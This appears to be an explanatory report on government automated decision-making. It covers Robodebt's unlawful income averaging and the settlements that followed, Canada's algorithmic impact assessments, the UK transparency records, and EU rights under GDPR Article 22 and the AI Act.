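The government could take the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds or bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of around A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or almost nine in ten.

Some recipients challenged their debts and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each win cancelled only that recipient's debt. Others with the same problem would probably never hear about these wins, because the tribunal did not normally publish its first-level decisions on welfare and the government could avoid a more prominent ruling by not appealing. The government knew about the rulings and had also received legal advice that averaging was unlawful, but nothing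 forced it to stop using the method on other recipients, and the scheme continued.

### What the Royal Commission found

A class action began in November 2019, the month Robodebt ended. In August 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice* repeats those words.

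The commission found that officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law required benefits to follow a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a document containing the department's advice that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the warning had disappeared. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the findings against him.

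The officials who designed the scheme were under pressure to save money. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. The commission thought it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then. Instead, the scheme continued for almost three more years.

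Human approval of each debt would not necessarily have solved this, because an official who checked the arithmetic and signed the letter would still have been approving an unlawful method. Someone had to check the method against the law before the scheme began, and the lawyers who did so had no power to stop it.

The commission made 57 recommendations. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review. The law firm Holding Redlich noted that agencies would explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works. They would also open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, the commission called for a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions.

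### The 2021 and 2025 settlements

In November 2020 the government settled the class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2024 two members of the class action tried to appeal against the first settlement on that basis.

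The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on June 23, 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer the payments and A$13.5 million for legal costs. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and both settlements, so it probably includes debts the government cancelled or repaid.

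People who paid money towards a false debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. If the government had collected the A$4,550 from the person in the averaging example, that person would already have had it back and could receive another A$1,750 without giving further evidence. Close relatives and partners who suffered a psychiatric illness because of a death connected to the debts can also claim. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028.

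The second settlement required people to register for payment, which the first had not. Only about 125,000 people registered in time, compared with the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. One person who objected to the change pointed out that many of those affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise that they had to register. The original scheme had penalised people for not answering letters, and the settlement again depended on their answering a notice, though the government had the records to identify them.

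### Australia's unfinished reforms

The government accepted recommendation 17.1 but had not introduced a general law on automated decisions by early December 2026. A consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*, counted 46 instances of legislation that already authorised automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with almost none. The Patents Act provision on computer decisions is legislation of this kind. The consultation ended in January 2025, and the department's *Attorney-General's Department Submission* (2026) showed that work on the framework was continuing in May 2026.

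In July the government chose the Attorney-General to lead the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on September 7. It would require agencies to disclose their use of automation, mandate human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no progress since the day she introduced it.

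Agencies have kept automating in the meantime. Since November 2025, assessors have met older people who need care and entered their information into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets their level of support. iTnews reported that some people whose health had declined received less support than before, and the assessors could not override the result. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by July. Chaney wrote that a later fix allowed changes only when a result was "clearly incorrect". The assessors were well placed to notice wrong results but could not correct them for most of a year.

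A bill on disability support would let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that MPs passed the bill in August. In October the employment department confirmed that some automated welfare penalties would resume after more than two years of suspensions over IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the department promised IT changes, better guidance and training, but that advocates complained it had not shown the problems were fixed.

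Australians still find it hard to learn which agencies use automation. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and public access to information, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed doing so. Two more were probably using automation without disclosing it, and the OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 were using it, according to its *ICON alert edition 23*. The OAIC has since updated its publication guidelines, according to *ICON alert edition 30*.

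From December 10, 2026, government agencies and businesses covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to disclose certain uses of software in their privacy policies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone. Even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count. The policy must list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved, but it doesn't need to explain exactly how the program works. The law gives people no general right to have a human review the result.

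An agency running Robodebt under this rule could probably comply by writing that it uses tax and benefit records to decide whether people owe money. It would not have to mention averaging, which was the fault. Recommendation 17.1 would have been far more useful, because a plain explanation of the process would have had to mention averaging. The Attorney-General's Department has warned that publishing technical details could raise fraud and security concerns. That is a sensible worry about some detection rules, but telling people that a program divides their annual income by 26 would not help anyone cheat.

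One strength of the duty is that an official's signature does not automatically exempt a system. In its guidance, the regulator considers how much the official relies on the output, whether the official can override it and how closely the program fits into the process. OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper submission questions* (2026) tests the limits of the duty with a fictional agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise aged care applications and recommend who is eligible, then make the final decision themselves.

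### What applies to patents

MiDAS and Robodebt lacked the main protection in patent examination, which is that the examiner has to show why a claim fails before the applicant has to answer. A patent application lapses if the applicant doesn't reply, but patent applicants expect letters from the office.

We can therefore infer almost nothing from Michigan's error rates about how often AI-assisted patent decisions are wrong. The Michigan and Australian systems applied crude rules to income records, while patent tools rank documents or summarise text. The harm also differs, because a wrong rejection can make an inventor lose a business but doesn't let the patent office take money from the inventor's wages.

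Michigan's cases that involved staff are the closest parallel, because human involvement didn't prevent wrong findings. Averaged wages probably looked like a fact in the file, and an AI summary that omits the lure application's definition of "transmitter" may look much the same to a patent examiner. The examiner has to check the application itself, just as Michigan's staff needed to find out what the claimant had earned each week.

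Like the tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board corrects one case at a time. Reversing a rejection does not fix a search tool that keeps suggesting the same irrelevant documents, or identify applicants who gave up after similar rejections. USPTO could record which tools examiners used in reversed cases and check other applications when a pattern appears. It would also need to sample unappealed decisions, since nobody had appealed any of Michigan's 44,000 wrong findings.

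Old errors may be harder to find at the patent office than they were in Michigan or Australia. Averaging was a fixed rule, so investigators could look for every case where the government had used it. A language model might leave a definition out of one application's summary and an exception out of another's, so investigators would have no single rule to search for. If the office has deleted the summaries, it can't compare them with the applications.

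## Canada and the United Kingdom: public records for each system

Canada and the United Kingdom require government departments to publish a separate record for many of the systems they use in decisions, usually with more detail than an entry in an American AI inventory. Canada's record is a risk assessment whose result determines how much notice, explanation and human involvement people get. The British record describes the tool but doesn't create any duties about how the decision is made.

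### Which systems Canada covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for departments. The directive's latest amendments date from June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The directive covers about 97 institutions and any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that don't use AI and systems that leave the final decision to an officer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as software that scores applicants, sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, or summarises a client's information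 for the officer deciding eligibility.

This test is much broader than the American one, which is met only when AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision. If the US patent office were a Canadian department, the test would almost certainly cover its AI summaries. It would probably also cover the C* label, because the label helps choose the examiner and set the hours.

Pilots also count if their results help decide real cases. Trials on sample data don't count, nor do spam filters or software that only checks whether an applicant has filled in every box.

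The guide also excludes systems that automate calculations or apply clear rules set by law, such as a minimum age of 18. This exclusion makes sense for a fee calculator, but an agency could have tried to use it for Robodebt, since dividing a year's income by 26 is a calculation. The better reading is that the directive would have covered Robodebt, because averaging replaced a judgement about when the person had earned the money, but someone in the agency would have had to notice that difference.

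The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays several benefits, is exempt from the directive under its own statute. National security systems are also exempt, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly, for example by using them on a new group of people.

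### How the questionnaire produces a level

The department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. It must publish the second version on the government's open data portal, in English and French. Under the current scoring rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the calculation has three steps:

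1. Add up the answers to 65 questions about risk. The maximum is 169 points, and the total is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the answers to 41 questions about how the department manages the risks. If this mitigation score is at least 80 percent of the maximum of 77, take 15 percent off the raw score.
3. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25 percent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

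The weights matter because a person has to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. Questions about the system's data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for its impact on people, rights and the environment. The type of decision is worth at most 8. A system that scored the maximum for impact and decision type, and zero on everything else, would get 60 out of 169 points, or 36 percent, which is only Level II. No real system would score zero on all the other questions, but a severe effect on people isn't enough by itself to require a human decision.

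Good risk management can also remove the requirement for a human decision. A raw score of 95 is 56 percent, or Level III. The 15 percent deduction lowers it to 48 percent, or Level II. The deduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards, but a department that promises other safeguards could avoid having to provide a human decision, which is itself a safeguard.

The instructions for unknown answers seem to be a mistake. Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. That is cautious for a question about safeguards, but for a question about risk it lets a department lower its score by not finding out the answer.

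### What each level requires

The table shows the main duties in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the 2025 amendments. The final wording may differ in places.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Same as Level I | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
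| Peer review | None | At least one expert, with the review or a summary published | Same as Level II | At least two experts |
| Explanation | Published description of how the system works | Also an individual explanation for anyone refused a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human role | System can decide alone, but people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
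| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Recourse | Tell people how to challenge the decision, through timely and accessible routes | Same | Same | Same |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required people to make the final decisions at Levels III and IV, and let systems at the lower levels decide alone. A Level II system can therefore refuse someone a benefit without human approval, as long as the person gets an explanation and a way to challenge the refusal.

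The duty to give an individual explanation is the most useful one for someone who wants to contest a decision. Under the draft, the explanation must cover the main factors behind the system's output, including their weights, and how officers used that output. If the US patent office had the same duty, it would have to tell the fishing lure's inventor how the examiner had used an AI summary.

The draft also required departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrides the system. Canadian departments would therefore know how often people override their systems, a figure that is missing for Medicare's WISeR programme, though the draft didn't require them to publish it. It also dropped an earlier duty to release the government's own source code, though that duty had many exceptions.

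### The study permit assessment

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has published many of the best-known assessments. One covers software that sorts applications from foreign students who want to extend their stay. According to the Open Government Portal, this assessment was released on November 12, 2025, and last updated on March 31, 2026.

The software uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to identify routine applications, and it can find those applicants eligible. An officer then checks their admissibility to Canada, including criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. If the software can't find an applicant eligible, an officer assesses the whole application.

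The assessment gave the system a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). The raw score is 34 percent of the current maximum of 169. The mitigation score is 90 percent of its maximum, so the department can deduct 15 percent from the raw score, which lowers the result to 29 percent. The system is at Level II with or without the deduction.

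An applicant can learn quite a lot from this assessment:

- The software handles every application to extend a study permit from within Canada.
- It uses the application form and supporting documents, medical results, border and police information, and data from partner countries.
- The department left out training data from before 2024, because the rules for foreign students changed around then.
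- The software never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.
- Officers don't see the software's rules or its analysis.
- A refused applicant can apply again within 90 days or ask the Federal Court to review the decision.

The department does not show officers the rules, in order to reduce automation bias. This should stop officers from adopting the software's reasoning, but they may still be able to tell that the software did not approve an application, and may take that as a warning.

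A tool that only approves people can still affect who gets refused. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 eligible applicants. The software approves the eligibility of 800 in the first group and 400 in the second, and officers assess the rest, wrongly refusing 5 percent of them. The first group gets 10 wrongful refusals and the second gets 30. The second group would probably wait longer too, and the average wait was already 162 days when the assessment came out.

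IRCC plans to compare error rates between demographic groups, which is the right check for this problem. But a department must publish its assessment before the system goes into use, so at first it can describe only the plan. Applicants would also need the results, which would fit well under the directive's separate duty to publish information on a system's effectiveness.

The rules themselves may also stay hidden. Only people with access to a decision tree can see why it produced a result, although Immigration News Canada wrote that anyone can. In its assessment of a similar tool for work permits, IRCC (2023) wrote that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public" to protect the immigration system. Applicants could misuse a rule about which bank balance counts as routine, so the department's concern is reasonable. It could still publish the general factors and the share of applications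 that the tool approves.

The work permit tool scored 52 for risk and 35 for mitigation. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which probably applied at the time, had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. Against those maximums, the work permit tool scored 41 percent for risk, which is again Level II, and 76 percent for mitigation, just below the threshold for the deduction.

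An applicant generally can't learn from either assessment what the software did with their file. A student whose extension is refused may get an explanation from the officer that doesn't mention the software, because the officer made the decision without seeing its analysis. The department can truthfully say that the refusal was "based wholly on manual review", even if the student needed a full review because of the software's sorting.

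### How well departments comply

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists 12 tools with completed assessments, though some tools may share an assessment. The list includes tools that approve the eligibility of spouses, visitors and sponsors of refugees. It is far more useful than the US patent office's scattered press releases and webinars because it gives each tool's task, the source of its rules and the status of its assessment in one place.

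The assessments can also be timely. The Open Government Portal shows that the department released its assessment of software for sorting overseas visitor visa applications on January 21, 2022. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that the software would help officers with all such applications. An applicant in the United States might have had to wait for the next year's inventory to find similar information.

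The list also has gaps, because IRCC considers an assessment unnecessary for five tools. One of them can give final approval to electronic travel authorisations, which many visitors need to fly to Canada, but the department built it before the directive took effect. The other four assign applications to officers using rules that officers wrote. IRCC reasons that these four tools don't make or recommend a decision about a client.

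That argument is convincing if a tool only divides work by office or language, but less so if its rules sort people by how risky or complicated they seem, because the government's guide covers systems that use criteria based on officers' judgement and support a decision at any point. The US patent office could make the same argument about the C* label. In both countries, an agency can treat routing as office administration even when it affects how closely an official examines someone's case.

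Another tool, Chinook, gathers application information into one spreadsheet for officers. Its assessment was "in progress" although officers were already using it. Chinook dates from before the directive, so this is not necessarily a breach, but it is one of the tools that refused applicants and their lawyers most want to know about.

Peer reviews vary in how useful they are. The published review of the visitor visa software dates from 2018, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the directive, which came later. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* reports that data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry reviewed a tool that handles work permits for young people on exchange programmes, using documents IRCC supplied. An outside team can find a weak method from documents,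 but it may miss problems that appear only in tests on real files.

Few public audits seem to check whether departments follow the directive. In a reply to a parliamentary question, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) stated that nobody had found the department in breach and that it had received a perfect score on the relevant questions in a government management review. That score is stronger evidence that the department completes its paperwork than that its software works. The US inspector general's audit of the patent office's tools went considerably deeper.

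Canada also began publishing a wider AI register in November 2025. The government compiled the first version from existing assessments and from answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, so it probably didn't have a complete list of its AI systems before. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (June 2026) described the register as the public's source on where and how federal institutions use AI.

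### The British recording standard

The British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. It later extended the duty to public bodies that are outside the departments and either deliver services or deal directly with the public. Councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily.

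In Britain, a tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. A chatbot on a government website can therefore need a record, while Canada's directive would exclude it if it only directed people to web pages. The British duty covers pilots and working tools but not early research.

Each record starts with a short summary for general readers, followed by more detailed sections on:

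- who owns the tool, who supplied it and whom to contact
- what it is for, what it replaced and which alternatives the body considered
- how its output enters the decision, what officials do with it and how people can appeal
- the models, their performance and the data behind them
- the risks, and any impact assessments

The sections on officials' role and on performance go further than anything in the American inventory, but their quality depends on how departments answer. A department can write that an official reviews every case without saying how much time the official has or what share of outputs officials reject.

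The Food Standards Agency's record for its hygiene tool shows what the standard can do. The tool predicts which food businesses are likely to have poor hygiene, to help councils decide which to inspect first. The record explains that the prediction doesn't replace an inspection or set the business's official rating. A café owner can learn from it that software may have affected the date of an inspection, but not what the tool predicted for the café. That omission matters less than it would if the tool recommended the rating, because an inspector still has to find a real problem before the café gets a bad one.

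Departments can withhold a record on national security grounds. They can also leave out information that freedom-of-information law would protect, such as a supplier's trade secrets or details that would help people evade law enforcement, but they should normally publish the rest. As with the American rules, outsiders cannot easily check whether a missing record is exempt or late.

Many records were late. In November 2024, nine months after the duty began for departments, the Guardian reported that the public register held only nine records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 by January 2025 and criticised the slow progress in a March report. The number has risen since, but it is hard to judge how complete the register is without knowing how many tools should have a record.

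### A Home Office tool that campaigners found first

One of the missing tools was Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses in immigration enforcement. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through freedom-of-information requests and published its findings in November 2024. The register had no record of the tool at that time.

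The tool recommends which cases officials should work on and what they might do next. According to the documents, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office defended the tool as a way to organise work and said that an official reviewed every recommendation.

Both accounts can be true, because officials can review every recommendation and still find it easier to accept doubtful ones than to reject them. The British standard includes a question about how officials review a tool's output, so a candid record could have revealed this without freedom-of-information requests, though a brief one could have said only that officials review the output.

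### The two designs compared

| Question | Canada | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the system get a risk level? | Yes, one of four | No |
| When is the record due? | Before the system goes into use | For pilots and working tools |
| Must people get notice? | Yes | Not under the standard |
| Must a refused person get an explanation? | Yes, from Level II | Not under the standard |
| Must a person make the final decision? | At Levels III and IV | Not under the standard |
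| Does the record include the tool's performance? | Mostly plans for testing and monitoring | Yes, there is a field for it |

British law includes the standard, but people also have rights under data protection legislation. That legislation's rules on automated decisions changed on February 5, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

Canada's system is better for a person who has been refused something, because the department must give them an explanation whether or not they have heard of the assessment. Its weakness is that so much depends on a risk score the department gives its own tool. A British department's record triggers no further requirements, so the department has less reason to understate a tool's risk, but also less reason to think hard about the tool while filling in the form.

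The British form is probably better for a journalist or researcher who wants to know how a tool works. A government could combine the two systems by adopting Canada's duties and adding the British form's fields for the model's performance and the official's role. It would also need someone outside the department to check the answers.

### Whether people use the records

There is little evidence so far that people use either kind of record to get decisions overturned. No prominent case in Canada or Britain appears to have depended on one.

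Applicants have had trouble persuading Canadian courts to overturn immigration refusals over the use of AI. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that the decision had relied on the Chinook software. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the material but found that an officer had made the decision. It also held that any use of AI had no bearing on whether the decision was reasonable. The directive probably wouldn't have helped him much, because it is government policy and doesn't clearly give applicants a right to sue.

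A patent applicant in the United States is in much the same position. In both countries, this approach does little to help someone whose case the software sorted badly.

Challenges to a whole tool have worked better. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove took the Home Office to court over software that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. The Home Office dropped the software that August, before the court had ruled. This also helped applicants who had never heard of the tool, which an individual appeal would not have done. The recording standard didn't exist yet, so the case isn't evidence that records work. But the campaigners had to know that the tool existed and roughly how it sorted people, and a good record would give the next group that information much sooner.

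## European rights to human intervention and explanation

Unlike Canada's directive, which is government policy, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a law that binds companies and public bodies. Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken it can complain to a regulator and go to court. Since 2018, the GDPR has restricted decisions made by computers alone. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for certain uses of AI, including many in which an official makes the final decision, but most of those duties don't apply yet.

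### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit payment has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example of a decision the right covers.

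This reads like a right that each person has to claim. But in CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court treated it as a general prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

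Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A benefit office will usually need the second exception, which requires lawmakers to authorise the automation, because the office has no contract with claimants and people can't freely refuse consent to an agency that controls their income. The CJEU held that the safeguards in the authorising law must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. This human review differs from human approval because the decision may already have taken effect.

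Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, an agency can't avoid the prohibition on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign every output. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

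OQ therefore had nobody to ask. The lender had made the decision but generally wouldn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA knew how it worked but denied deciding anything. In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
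2. Software produced the score, and nobody disputed that this was automated profiling.
3. The score affected people significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when it was too low.

After this ruling, Article 22 can apply even when a person is involved at the end of the process. A court can also consider how far an earlier output determined the result. A public agency that buys risk scores from a vendor and rejects nearly everyone with a bad score could be in much the same position as the banks.

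However, the ruling depends heavily on the facts of the case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of what the German court had found about banks' behaviour. If one agency refused 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refused 60, the first would resemble the banks in the case, but the second would be hard to classify because the CJEU set no percentage. Even the 98 refusals could come from careful officials using an accurate tool, and it is unclear from the judgment whether those officials would be drawing strongly on the score.

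The court was also worried about a gap between separate organisations. That part of its reasoning is weaker when one agency both runs the tool and makes the decision, because the person at least knows whom to ask.

OQ did not win outright either, because the court left the German judges to decide whether a national law on credit scoring authorised what SCHUFA did. Those judges had already expressed serious doubts.

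### What an organisation has to explain

When Article 22 applies, a person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

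An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not an adequate explanation. The ruling became final, but the company told CK nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce it. She went back to court. An expert appointed by the judges thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check the answer.

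In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. If she has actually lived there for five, she can see that the company's data is wrong and dispute it.

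A general description of the system would not meet this standard. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract differed from the score it had sent her. Under a similar rule, the Australian government would have had to tell people with Robodebt debts that it had averaged their income.

The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Having a regulator or court review the information is sensible for software that agencies buy, because a judge can check the vendor's claim without showing the code to its competitors. But the process can be slow. More than five years after CK first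 won, the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

The right to an explanation covers only automated decisions in the Article 22 sense, so a person may not get one if an official really decided their case. It also doesn't guarantee everything on the expert's list. CK can use a separate right of access to check that her address is correct, but she might not learn enough to show that the formula gives addresses too much weight.

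The court held that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. Complying will be difficult for an agency that lets a large language model make decisions, because the model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

### Which uses the AI Act covers

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and justice. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. In the United States, by contrast, the federal personnel office has advised that an official's independent review generally keeps a hiring tool out of the high-impact category.

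A provider can still exempt a listed tool that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the tool profiles people. The examples in European Commission's *Essential Services* show how this could work for benefits and healthcare:

| Tool | Commission's view |
| --- | --- |
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags a claim so that an official checks it for fraud | High-risk |
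| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that the official must also review | Listed, but exempt |
| Only suggests which official should assess a claim | Not listed |

The fraud example is encouraging because it reflects how a flag can delay or suspend a payment before anyone has decided the case. The exemption for summaries is riskier because it relies on the official reviewing the reports, and the agency may have bought the tool to save that time. The draft guidelines do limit one obvious way around the rules. If several tools together influence a decision, the European Commission would assess them as one system, so a summary that feeds into a recommendation could lose its exemption.

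The Commission presented the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) noted that there was no formal timetable for adopting them and that even the final version would not be binding.

### Duties for public bodies

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. These are the main duties for a public body that uses a high-risk system:

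| Duty | What the public body must do |
| --- | --- |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Assign trained, competent people with the authority to oversee the system |
| Notice (Article 26) | Tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them |
| Rights assessment (Article 27) | Before first use, describe who could be harmed and how, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints, then notify the regulator |
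| Registration (Article 49) | Register its use of the system in an EU database |
| Explanation (Article 86) | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

One exception is that entries on policing and migration go into a part of the database that the public can't see. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can override its output and stay aware of automation bias.

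American federal rules have had no equivalent to the European notice duty since 2025. The registration duty is closer to the American inventory, which lists systems rather than individual cases.

Article 86 could help many people whom the GDPR leaves out, because it covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of an AI system's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict this right to an explanation, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

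AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that the Article 86 right may have limited practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. That is fair for fully automated decisions but less convincing for decision support, which the GDPR right often doesn't cover. BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argued in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should let people recognise when someone has violated their rights. An agency might offer much less, such as a sentence confirming that software produced a risk score and an official considered it. Article 86 doesn't include a right to human review or an appeal, so the person needs another law for those.

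### The new dates

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than a month earlier, the EU postponed them through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The dates now in force are:

- **December 2, 2027:** The rules on classification, human oversight, notice and rights assessments start to apply to the listed uses.
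- **August 2, 2030:** Public bodies must comply even for systems that were already in service before the 2027 date.

The postponement does not mention registration or Article 86, so both have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define that term. An agency that received an Article 86 request today could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

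The 2030 date covers more systems than it appears to, because under the amended rules it depends on when the first unit of a model entered service. An agency that installs a system in 2028 may therefore have until 2030 if another customer was using the same model before December 2027. A significant design change ends this grace period, which gives agencies a reason to keep an old version when a better one is available. In the meantime, people affected by these systems have to rely mainly on the GDPR and their own country's laws.

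### Britain's looser rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* described a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explained that the rules remain stricter for sensitive data. A disability benefit decision that depends on medical records is therefore harder to automate than a parking permit decision.

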